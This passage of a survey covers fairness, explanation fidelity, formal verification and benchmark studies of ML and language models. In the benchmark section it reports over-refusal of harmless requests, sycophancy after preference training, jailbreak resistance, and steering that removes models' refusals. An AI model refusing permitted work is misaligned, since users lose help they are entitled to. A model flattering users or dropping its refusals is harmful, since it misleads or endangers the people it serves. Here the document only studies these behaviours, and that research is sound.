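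Giving the two groups equal weight wouldn't help here, because the salary rule would still have the higher average. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that balancing the groups before fitting the trees did not reliably reduce the gaps. For LIME, giving extra weight to examples that a first attempt got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data.

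The group with the least faithful explanations may be the majority. In the Adult Income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the lower figure was 6.9 points below the average. The lower figure must be for men, who make up two thirds of the dataset, because if it were for women, it would be about 14 points below the average. One likely reason for the gap is that models predict a high income for few women, so an explanation that almost never predicts one for women will usually match the model. High fidelity for a group therefore doesn't guarantee informative explanations.

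Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to separate possible causes of LIME's gaps. They varied one difference between the groups at a time. The largest gaps, all for neural networks, were:

| Difference between the groups | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| The same feature predicts different outcomes | 27.6 points |
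| Training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| One group has fewer training examples | 1.6 points |
| An important feature is missing | 1.6 points |

The small effect of group size makes sense for LIME, because it fits each person's explanation separately, so the majority has no direct influence on it. How sharply the model's output changes near each group's members matters more. The gap was 27.6 points when group membership was not among the network's inputs and 5.9 points when it was. In this simulation, the other features almost reveal the group, so the network could probably infer it from them. That would produce sharp changes in the output that a linear formula cannot match.

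With logistic regression, the same difference between groups led to gaps of less than one point, although the model's own accuracy became more unequal. So a model can be equally easy to explain for both groups but wrong more often about one of them.

Mhasawade and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of men and women from the Adult Income data and still found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points. Including gender slightly widened these gaps, the opposite of the simulation result. Whether to include group membership therefore depends on the data.

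Making the complex model fairer doesn't reliably close the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a fairer network on the bar exam data, reducing its parity gap from 14 to 9 points. The fidelity gap of the tree explanations fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in how well the explanations ranked people in the order of the network's decisions rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

Fidelity gaps also affect how fair the model looks. Let B(x) be the model's prediction, E(x) the explanation's prediction, and e(x) = E(x) − B(x) the error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

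parity gap of E − parity gap of B = average e in group 1 − average e in group 0

Errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. For LIME explanations of the neural network on Adult Income, the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, despite the 20.6-point fidelity gap. The explanations would therefore have given nearly the right parity gap, even though they misdescribed many individual decisions.

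### Equal explanations for equal applicants

Fidelity compares an explanation with the model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead compare explanations between people. They require that people with the same relevant features get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

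Here E(X) is the explanation and X_rel the features relevant to the decision.

The earlier bank that penalised group 1, approving anyone with x1 + x2 + x3 − a ≥ 2, shows how comparing explanations can reveal a disadvantage that comparing outcomes misses. Applicant Q, in group 0 with all three good features, scores 3. An otherwise identical applicant in group 1 scores 2, so the bank approves both. But any three of Q's four features form a sufficient explanation, while the other applicant's only sufficient explanation is {x1, x2, x3}. If a program picks at random among the sufficient explanations, the two applicants get different distributions of explanations. This difference reflects a real disadvantage, because the bank would refuse the applicant in group 1 if they lost one good feature, but would still approve Q.

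The requirement can also hold when the model is unfair. A program could report {x1, x2, x3} for both applicants, which would be correct in both cases but would hide the penalty. Popoola and Sheppard warn that fair explanations do not imply a fair model.

They attribute unequal explanations to three causes: data that represent the groups differently, explanation methods that fit the model badly, and suggested changes that are harder for one group to make. For example, advice to stay longer in a job is less useful to people on short contracts. They also argue that explanations should be equally understandable and usable for all groups, which they call epistemic fairness. They report that no existing metric measures it.

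### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

Dai and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a fidelity gap could cause harm, in which a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant features such as the name of the hospital. Doctors overrule the model for male patients because accurate explanations reveal this flaw. For female patients, the explanations misleadingly list plausible symptoms, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

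Neither Dai and colleagues nor Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. As they widened the fidelity gap between men and women, the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions widened too. They estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could get a wrong decision as a result. But they took the officer's responses to explanations from experiments on a different task, so they assumed that explanations influence decisions and calculated only the consequences.

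Experiments with people cast doubt on whether explanations reliably expose bad models. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the model's mistakes, possibly because they had too much information. This weakens the argument that people correct rules they can see, although the study concerned mistakes in general rather than unfairness. Dai and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who showed that explanations misstating the importance of race or gender could lead users to believe that a biased model is fair.

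People's opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Buçinca and others, who found that people wrongly trusted the explanations they considered most useful.

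## How fairness can be checked by proof, by audit and by explanation

People do not reliably notice unfairness by reading explanations, so a bank or a regulator may prefer to check for it by calculation. How hard that is depends on what they mean by fairness. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines individual fairness at two levels. A model is fair to one applicant if changing only the protected features does not change the decision, and it is fair over the whole input space if this holds for every possible applicant. With a single yes-or-no protected feature, checking one applicant takes two runs of the model. Checking every possible applicant this way soon becomes impractical, because a form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about a trillion possible sets of answers.

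For the bank that approves an application if x1 + x2 + x3 − a ≥ 2, the group a changes the decision only for applicants with exactly two of the three good features. That covers three of the eight possible feature combinations, so the rule is fair to applicants with the other five combinations but not over the whole input space.

A gap in approval rates also depends on how common each combination is, as in the earlier example with the same rule. Checking a group's approval rate therefore requires a probability model or a sample of the applicants, and the conclusion holds only for the population that the model or sample represents.

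### Proofs about every possible applicant

To prove individual fairness over all inputs, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, give a solver two copies of the same network, one for each of two unknown applicants. The applicants must match on everything except the protected feature, and the solver looks for a pair that gets different decisions. On its own, the solver settled only one of 25 networks within 30 hours. Fairify makes the task easier in four steps:

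1. It divides the input space into regions, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week.
2. In each region, it calculates bounds on every neuron and deletes the neurons that can never switch on there.
3. It gives the solver 100 seconds to find an unfairly treated pair in the smaller network or prove that none exists.
4. If the solver runs out of time, Fairify also deletes some neurons that never switched on for 1,000 simulated applicants, then tries again. A proof from this step covers only the pruned network, so the bank would have to use that network instead of the original.

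The networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Fairify determined whether 19 of them were fair in 30 minutes, and three more with a one-hour limit. All 22 were unfair. A single violating pair anywhere in the input space makes a network unfair, while a proof of fairness has to cover every region, so this result is less serious than it sounds. One network trained on German credit data was fair in 199 of its 201 regions. The people in a violating pair may also be rare. One pair was two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week.

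Measuring how much of the input space a model treats fairly is more informative. FairQuant, a tool built by Kim and colleagues, calculates the range of a network's output over a region of inputs, once for each group. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the whole region is fair. Otherwise the tool splits the region and tries again. In their example, a network makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, zero to five years of experience, and gender. There are 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. After the first split, FairQuant proves that the network is fair to all 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5. After the second, it proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3, so the network is fair to at least 60% of the pairs. FairQuant often finished in seconds on networks where Fairify timed out after 30 minutes.

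An ordinary robustness verifier can't replace such a tool, because proving robustness over the whole input space would mean proving that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful model.

In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) calculate the exact share of inputs for which changing a protected feature can reverse the decision, for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf. Overlaying all the trees produces smaller boxes, and the model's output is constant within each. Their program, BoxQTE, searches for pairs of boxes with opposite decisions where changing a protected feature can move an input from the first box to the second. It works out which part of the first box this affects, then adds up the affected parts of all the boxes without counting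 any part twice. If stopped early, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the share.

They tested BoxQTE on ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, trained on five datasets. It found the exact answer in all 25 main tests, taking 131 seconds on average. The best of three versions of the region-splitting approach found it in nine. In a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, changing the customer's age could alter the prediction for 8.2% of the input space. Larger ensembles would take much longer, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

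These percentages are shares of possible inputs, which can differ from the share of people affected. The lending rule is unfair for 37.5% of the possible combinations of features, but if 90% of applicants have all three good features and the rest have exactly two, it is unfair to only 10% of applicants. To calculate the share of applicants, the bank has to weight each combination by how common it is, which again requires information about the population.

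### Proofs about a population

Individual fairness does not guarantee equal approval rates, so group fairness needs separate proofs. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) proposed proving or disproving that a program is fair relative to a model of the population. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, a tool for doing this.

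The population model is a short program that generates random people. For example, it might draw their years of experience from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. FairSquare tries to establish whether

Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε

It proceeds as follows:

1. It translates the population model and the hiring rule into one logical formula. The solutions form a region, such as all the random draws that produce a minority applicant who gets hired.
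2. A solver finds a box inside this region.
3. FairSquare calculates the probability that a random person falls in the box. This is easy because the draws are independent, so the probabilities for the sides of the box can simply be multiplied.
4. It repeats this with boxes that don't overlap. Their total probability is a lower bound on the probability of the region.
5. It does the same for everything outside the region, which gives an upper bound. It stops when the bounds show which side of 1 − ε the ratio is on.

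In one example, an employer hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. The rule doesn't use ethnicity, but in the population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the ratio of the minority hiring rate to the majority hiring rate was below 0.9. When the rule gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9.

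Albarghouthi and colleagues also trained 11 small models on census data to predict who has a high income, and altered two of them to make versions more favourable to women. They combined each of the 13 models with three population models. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. However, 11 of the 21 proofs of fairness used a population model in which all features were independent, so sex could not affect the outcome through other features. One decision tree that did not use sex was fair under this model but unfair under both of the more realistic ones. A valid proof of group fairness can therefore be wrong about the real world if its population model is unrealistic.

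The method also handles only tiny networks. The largest one it settled had two inputs and two hidden neurons.

### Audits by sampling

Sampling avoids this limit on size but introduces a small chance of error. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, sample simulated people from a population model, run the classifier on them and compare the groups' rates. Their tool, VeriFair, took 697 seconds to check a network with about 16 million parameters. The chance of a wrong answer was at most one in 10 billion.

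Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the bank's parity gap to within three percentage points. She draws n applicants at random from each group and records the bank's decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, implies that

Pr(the estimated gap is off by more than t) ≤ 2·exp(−n·t²)

For t = 0.03 and a 5% chance of a larger error, n has to be at least ln(40)/0.0009, or 4,099 applicants from each group. If she finds approval rates of 50% and 38%, she can be 95% confident that the true gap is between 9 and 15 points. Other requirements lead to these sample sizes:

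| Margin of error | Applicants per group, 5% chance of a larger error | Applicants per group, one in 10 billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,476 | 9,488 |
| 3 points | 4,099 | 26,355 |
| 1 point | 36,889 | 237,190 |

The number of applicants needed grows much more slowly with certainty than with precision. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in 10 billion requires about six times as many applicants, while reducing the margin of error from three percentage points to one requires nine times as many.

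The size of the model does not appear in the formula, so a larger model makes each query slower but does not require the auditor to make more of them. This matters for language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, points out that they are also often closed-source.

The formula also assumes that the auditor chooses n in advance. If she looks at the results after every query and stops as soon as they seem clear, she will be wrong more often. Bastani and colleagues use a stricter inequality that is valid no matter when sampling stops, so VeriFair can collect only as much data as it needs. VeriFair may never stop if the true ratio lies exactly on the threshold.

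Finding the right people can be harder than querying the model. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor must go through about 205,000 random applications to find 4,099 of its members. To check equal opportunity, she needs 4,099 people from each group who would repay, but nobody observes whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

Sampling gives a weaker result for individual fairness. Suppose the auditor submits n random applications twice, changing only the group, and the decision never changes. If the group mattered for a share p of applicants, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 applications, but she can't conclude that it is zero.

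Programs that search for violations can miss them too. Zhao and colleagues compared BoxQTE, which can read the model's trees, with four such programs that could only query the model. In one test on law school data, violations made up 0.09% of the input space, and two of the four programs found none in an hour. BoxQTE found all of them in under four minutes.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists further weaknesses of outside audits, none of which a larger sample would solve. The auditor's reference data may be unsuitable, the audit can leak details of a confidential model, and everyone has to trust the auditor. Nor does an audit guarantee that the bank uses the audited model for its customers.

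### What explanations add to an audit

An auditor can learn more from an explained decision than from a bare yes or no. Suppose the bank adopts a fair rule that approves anyone with at least two of the features x1, x2 and x3. An auditor who sees only decisions has to try all 16 inputs to be certain that the group never matters. If each decision comes with a correct sufficient explanation, six decisions can be enough. The explanation "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" covers four inputs, because x3 and the group can take any value. Three such explanations for approvals and three for refusals cover all 16 inputs without mentioning the group. The reduction can be much larger with more features. An explanation that fixes three of 20 yes-or-no features covers 131,072 inputs.

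Even a single explanation can prove that a rule is unfair. By Darwiche and Hirth's theorem, if a sufficient explanation includes a protected feature, the rule makes at least one biased decision. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, one contrastive explanation may also be enough. The shortest change that reverses a linear model's decision is parallel to its weights, so it shows whether group membership has a nonzero weight.

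These savings depend on explanations that hold over large regions or on knowing the form of the model. LIME and similar methods describe a model only near one applicant. Two models can behave identically around every applicant the auditor has asked about, and so have the same local explanations, while one of them discriminates against other applicants. Accurate local explanations can therefore expose unfairness towards the people they describe, but without further assumptions they cannot show that the whole model is fair.

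Local explanations are also hard to check for accuracy. An auditor can test whether an explanation of one decision is consistent with the model's decisions on similar applicants. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object that individual customers cannot collect enough decisions to run this test, and cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that such audits are hard even in principle.

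A calculation suggests one reason. Suppose an explanation applies as long as each of 20 features changes by no more than 10% of its range in either direction. The explanation then covers 0.2²⁰ of the input space, or about one part in 100 trillion. If applicants were spread evenly, the auditor would almost never find two in the same region. Real applicants are more alike, but an auditor would still need many queries chosen to test each explanation.

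Explanations can also be misleading or manipulated, as Vidal and Ferry note, which is a particular concern when the model's owner supplies them.

### Proofs about confidential models

A bank can keep its model secret and still prove certain facts about it. It first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then give a customer a zero-knowledge proof that a calculation with those weights gave a certain result, which reveals nothing else about the weights. If every customer checks proofs against the same commitment, the bank can't use different models for different people without failing the check.

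FairProof gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness, in the form of a distance ε. The certificate guarantees that the decision would stay the same whatever the customer's protected features were, even if the other features changed by up to ε. The bank would refuse applicant P if P's group were different and nothing else changed, so P could not get a certificate above zero.

To calculate ε, the bank fixes the protected features at each possible combination of values and measures how far the other features are from the decision boundary. The smallest of these distances is the certificate. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where it is linear, so the program starts in the customer's region and explores neighbouring ones in order of distance until it reaches the boundary. Each piece of the boundary is part of a larger flat surface. The program measures the distance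 to that surface because this is easier to prove, so the result may understate ε but never overstates it.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on networks with two hidden layers and at most ten hidden neurons in total. On German credit data, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and customers could check it in seconds. The method may not be feasible for large networks, because the program may have to explore a huge number of regions.

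*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) handles much larger models by proving a bound on unfairness. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. Such a proof can fail for a fair model if the bound is too loose. *FairZK* certifies a model, while FairProof certifies a model's treatment of a single customer.

ExpProof applies the same cryptographic tools to LIME. To prevent the bank from choosing variants of an application that give a convenient explanation, the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the variants. Finding the best linear formula inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank finds it beforehand and proves only that it is optimal, by showing that its error matches a lower limit on the error of any such formula. Yadav and colleagues report that, for neural networks and standard LIME, a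 proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

Such a proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. It doesn't show that the decision was fair or that LIME's formula describes the model well, so explanations can still be less faithful for some groups than for others. A FairProof certificate does concern fairness, but it covers only one customer and the features that the bank treats as protected. It can therefore miss discrimination by postcode, and it doesn't limit the gap in approval rates between groups.

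Errors can also enter before the model runs. Dolcetti and colleagues note that few verification methods cover data processing. If the bank's software loses part of the employment history of people who have changed their names, more women than men may appear to be new to their jobs. The bank could still prove that its model treats identical records identically, even though the records are wrong.

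## Studies that measure several properties in the same models

Most of the experiments described so far measured one or two properties. To study several together, researchers can score many models on each property and check whether those that do well on one also do well on another. A correlation may come from a shared cause, such as model size. Researchers can also change a single model, for instance by retraining it to be fairer, and score it before and after. This shows how that change affects the other properties, but another way of making the model fairer may affect them differently.

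Either result can depend on the choice of metric. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a more robust one. The old model approved 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and the new one approves 80% and 55%. The gap in approval rates has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points, so greater robustness seems to have reduced fairness. But group B's approval rate has risen from 50% to 69% of group A's, so by this ratio the new model is both fairer and more robust. If the bank compares refusals instead, the new model looks less fair again, because group B's refusal rate has risen from 1.33 to 2.25 times group A's. Fairness metrics can also disagree on real data. Adversarial training slightly narrowed the parity gap of Rivas and Frank's logistic model but widened its gap in true positive rates.

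### Four kinds of classifier on eight datasets

Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, believed that nobody had yet measured all these properties together across several model types and datasets. They trained logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and small neural networks. The eight datasets ranged from 297 heart patients to 1.1 million American mortgage applications. They trained and tested each model on five different splits of the data, using one metric for each property:

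- **Fairness:** the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's.
- **Explainability:** how closely LIME's weights for the features matched the effect of each feature on the model's confidence, averaged over 50 records.
- **Adversarial robustness:** the average size of the smallest change that an attack needed to reverse a prediction, for 20 records per run.
- **Stability under distribution shift:** the same scores on a different population, such as rural instead of urban households. The heart data were too small for this test.

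No model type was best at everything. LIME's explanations were usually most faithful for logistic regression and least faithful for neural networks. Random forests and gradient boosting were usually the most robust to attack, and neural networks were often the least. Gradient boosting was the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets, but LIME's explanations of it were often among the two least faithful.

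Fairness depended on the combination of model and data. On the mortgage data, logistic regression gave positive predictions to Black applicants only a quarter as often as to white applicants. The ratio was 0.95 for gradient boosting and 0.91 in the lenders' actual decisions. On data from a Portuguese bank, two of the models were biased against young customers and the other two against older ones.

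Singh and colleagues then reweighted the training examples to make the models fairer, giving each combination of group and outcome its own weight. This greatly reduced unfairness in all cases but tended to lower adversarial robustness, sometimes sharply, though robustness rose in a few cases. Faithfulness changed little, except in neural networks, where it often fell. The drop in robustness is consistent with Tran and colleagues' finding that fairness constraints can move a decision boundary closer to the data, but Singh and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the drop.

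These results are weak evidence about the properties themselves. Each model faced only 100 attacks per dataset, on 20 records in each of five runs, and an attack that searches less effectively on trees would make trees look more robust than they are. Logistic regression had an advantage on explainability because LIME's linear formulas suit it. The metric measures how well LIME works on a model, not how well people can understand the model. One of the shifted datasets, on German borrowers, has 37 people, only seven of them women, so a fairness ratio calculated from it means little. Other equally accurate models of the same type might also have scored differently.

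The paper's measure of accuracy is also uncertain. Balanced accuracy normally averages the accuracy on actual positives and on actual negatives, but the formula printed in the paper averages the accuracy of positive and negative predictions. Suppose 940 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and a model refuses only ten people, all of whom would default. The usual formula gives 58%, because the model identifies only ten of the 60 defaulters, while the printed formula gives 97%.

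### Benchmarks for language models

Language models have their own benchmarks that measure several properties. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust, from 2023, as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. DecodingTrust covers toxicity, stereotypes, two kinds of robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness. TrustLLM, from 2024, covers a similar list.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built one successor, TrustGen, to generate new test cases instead of reusing a fixed set. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, they conclude that improving one dimension of trustworthiness has a "ripple effect" on others, and give examples such as models so cautious that they refuse harmless requests. Their summary scores are poor evidence for this claim. For 16 of the 19 language models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal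 places, presumably because of a copying error. A correlation calculated from these scores would show a strong link that may not exist.

Across the eight image generators tested, the apparent trade-off between safety and fairness depends on a single model, DALL-E 3, which is by far the safest and the least fair. The correlation between the two properties is about −0.65 with DALL-E 3 included and about +0.59 without it.

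In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on a larger sample of 121 language models and combined the results into nine scores. Models that did well on adversarially altered sentences also tended to do well on unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English (r = 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). The clearest conflict was between resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and answering harmless questions (r = −0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20).

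Fairness and robustness scores have a correlation of about 0.66 across the 35 models in the extended results that were not distilled from other models. Part of this comes from model size. Without the six smallest models, which have about three billion parameters or fewer and mostly do badly on both, the correlation is 0.47. More capable models may simply answer both kinds of test more accurately, in which case making a given model more robust would not necessarily make it fairer.

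Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. After Llama-3.1-8B was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its adversarial robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 and its fairness score fell from 65.7 to 59.3. Deniz and colleagues argue that training only on DeepSeek-R1's outputs made the model overconfident, so that small changes in wording flip its answers. If they are right, a model can lose almost all its robustness without losing most of its fairness.

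However, the robustness tests offer only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.6. The model may often have failed to give a valid answer, because reasoning models deliberate at length before answering and the tests cut off every response at 2,048 tokens. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) describes a similar problem with refusals, which most trustworthiness metrics count as errors. A score can therefore fall because a model answers less often, even if its answers are no less robust or fair.

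Overall rankings also depend on how much weight each property gets. Among the 15 models with the highest average scores, Deniz and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked first with weights chosen for research use and fourteenth with those for a coding assistant. In the study's labels, "GPT-5", which tops the overall ranking, is the smaller GPT-5-mini, and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop in privacy score from GPT-4o (91.1) to "GPT-5" (69.4) therefore doesn't show that privacy got worse between full-sized models.

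### Side effects of preference training

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on human preferences. The model first imitates good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five properties before and after this training in four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used a public dataset of about 100,000 comparisons and two common algorithms for the second stage.

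On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. Only ethics improved, with the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise falling from 56.8% to about 40%.

The two largest changes may both come from a greater tendency to answer "yes", which has little to do with fairness or ethics. To measure bias, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements and counted every "yes" as biased. To measure ethics, they described 983 immoral actions, asked whether each was against human morality, and counted every "no" as an error. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get the worst possible score for bias and a perfect score for ethics. Preference training moved both scores in these directions. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise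 in bias comes from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but they attribute the gain in ethics to the values in the training data. Adding statements that contradict stereotypes and actions that are morally acceptable would help to separate these explanations.

### Side effects of defences and steering

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 language models that had a defence against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks with their versions from before it was added. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence significantly changed a risk that it wasn't meant to affect, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Most of these changes increased the risk. Defences against bias mostly increased privacy risks, but privacy defences had mixed effects on bias. In four of the cases where a risk had grown, a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning did not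 have the same effect, so the defence itself was probably responsible.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) overstates these results when it says that recent studies found training for one such property "consistently degraded others", because some defences also reduced other risks. The size of the effects is easy to misread because Meng and colleagues report relative changes, some above 100%. A risk that goes from 1% to 2.5%, for example, has risen by 150%. The results also depend on the strength of the test, since some defended models looked safer when asked directly for private data but leaked more under attacks designed to extract it.

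Steering changes a model without retraining it. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some behaviour, then add or remove it while the model runs. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce bias, reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements) or remove the model's refusals of harmful requests, and measured the effects on everything else with 18 datasets. If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ the score afterwards, they calculated

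effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the targeted tests

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²) over all other tests

Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two of the models. In one of these, reducing bias in its answers about people could make it agree more with openly toxic statements. Removing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B agree far more with such statements but hardly affected Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination shifted the political leaning of one model's answers to the left and another's to the right. A side effect found in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another. Siu and colleagues suggested superposition as a possible explanation but did not test it.

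The two formulas treat equal changes differently. Suppose steering raises the targeted score from 0.90 to 0.92 and lowers every other score from 0.90 to 0.88. Effectiveness is then 20% and entanglement only 2%. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which reaches 8.4 for bias, therefore doesn't mean the benefit is eight times the side effects. Entanglement also ignores direction, so it would still be 2% if every other score had risen to 0.92. Siu and colleagues say they chose absolute changes because relative ones would exaggerate small shifts in scores that are already high. They also publish the separate results with their signs.

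Compressing a model can also affect fairness and robustness differently. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) gives scores for Gemma-1.1-7B before and after pruning, which removes the weights that seem to matter least. SparseGPT and Wanda are two methods for choosing those weights.

| Version | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 44.7% |
| SparseGPT, any weights | 63.8% | 38.4% |
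| Wanda, any weights | 64.4% | 29.8% |
| SparseGPT, four of every eight weights | 65.2% | 32.7% |
| Wanda, four of every eight weights | 63.6% | 54.5% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 61.8% | 24.4% |

Robustness fell by four to seven points in every pruned version. Fairness fell by up to 20 points in four versions and rose by almost ten in the fifth. Because there was only one original model, the fairness changes may reflect the instability of the fairness score more than the effect of pruning.

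### The properties that benchmarks leave out

None of these language-model studies scores explainability or verifiability. Neither does *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), which tests models on mental health across eight dimensions, from crisis identification to ethics. The four properties form six pairs, and most of these benchmarks can address only the link between fairness and stability. Singh and colleagues covered three pairs by including explainability, but left out verifiability. So when a benchmark report concludes that the dimensions of trustworthiness depend on one another, its evidence doesn't cover most of the links between these four properties.

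These benchmarks also often measure a different kind of fairness from the one a bank has to ensure. The fairness score in *aiXamine* averages four tests. One measures how strongly a model's predictions of people's incomes depend on their group, and a perfect score on it amounts to demographic parity. The other three concern stereotypes, gendered language and whether a model favours particular ideologies, so a model could improve on them while its predictions became less equal across groups.

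The omissions are partly due to practical limits. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track explainability and fairness over time don't exist. Most of these benchmarks also use only a model's outputs, which is the only option for many proprietary models. They therefore can't measure verifiability, which also depends on the weights.

Leaving out verifiability can change which model looks best. A benchmark that measured only accuracy under attack would rank De Palma's adversarially trained networks above the certified ones, even though a verifier could prove almost none of the adversarially trained networks' robustness.

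## Choosing among equally accurate models

Most of the comparisons so far are between a few trained models. The same data usually allow many others that are about as accurate but may be fairer, more robust or easier to read. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. For a class of models F with average loss L on the data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest loss, it is

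R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε}

The tolerance ε is usually worth one to three percentage points of accuracy.

### Four lending rules

Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers of four types:

| Type of borrower | Group A | Group B | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, clean record and long job | 200 | 100 | 90% |
| Steady income only | 160 | 40 | 50% |
| Clean record and long job only | 40 | 160 | 52% |
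| None of the three | 100 | 200 | 10% |

It considers four rules. The attack in the next table can change any one feature of each application.

| Approve applicants who have | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Approved in A | Approved in B | Features to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady income | 73.6% | 0% | 72% | 28% | 1 |
| A clean record | 74.4% | 0% | 48% | 52% | 1 |
| At least two of the three | 74.4% | 54% | 48% | 52% | 3 |
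| All three | 73.6% | 37% | 40% | 20% | 3 |

No rule that uses only these features can beat 74.4% on these records, so all four rules are in the set for ε = 0.01.

Suppose the bank starts with the "all three" rule and wants to narrow the gap in approval rates. Switching to "at least two" makes the model fairer, more robust and slightly more accurate. Switching to "clean record" also narrows the gap, but accuracy under attack falls from 37% to zero. Comparing only "all three" and "clean record" would therefore make fairness and robustness seem to conflict. Singh and colleagues also compared individual models when they found that reweighting the data for fairness tended to lower robustness, so other equally accurate models might not have shown the same loss.

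Two properties conflict only if no model in the set has both. The table contains one such conflict. A rule that checks a single feature fails whenever an attacker changes that feature, so no one-feature rule can be robust to this attack.

"Clean record" and "at least two" also make the same decision about all 1,000 borrowers, so no test on these records can distinguish them, although one is far more robust. This is an example of underspecification, in which the data and the accuracy target do not determine how the trained model will behave elsewhere. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the problems that studying the whole set can help with.

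### Why noisy data favour simple models

A set of equally accurate models often includes readable ones, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They compared seven kinds of model on loan-default data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an additive model that people can read. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

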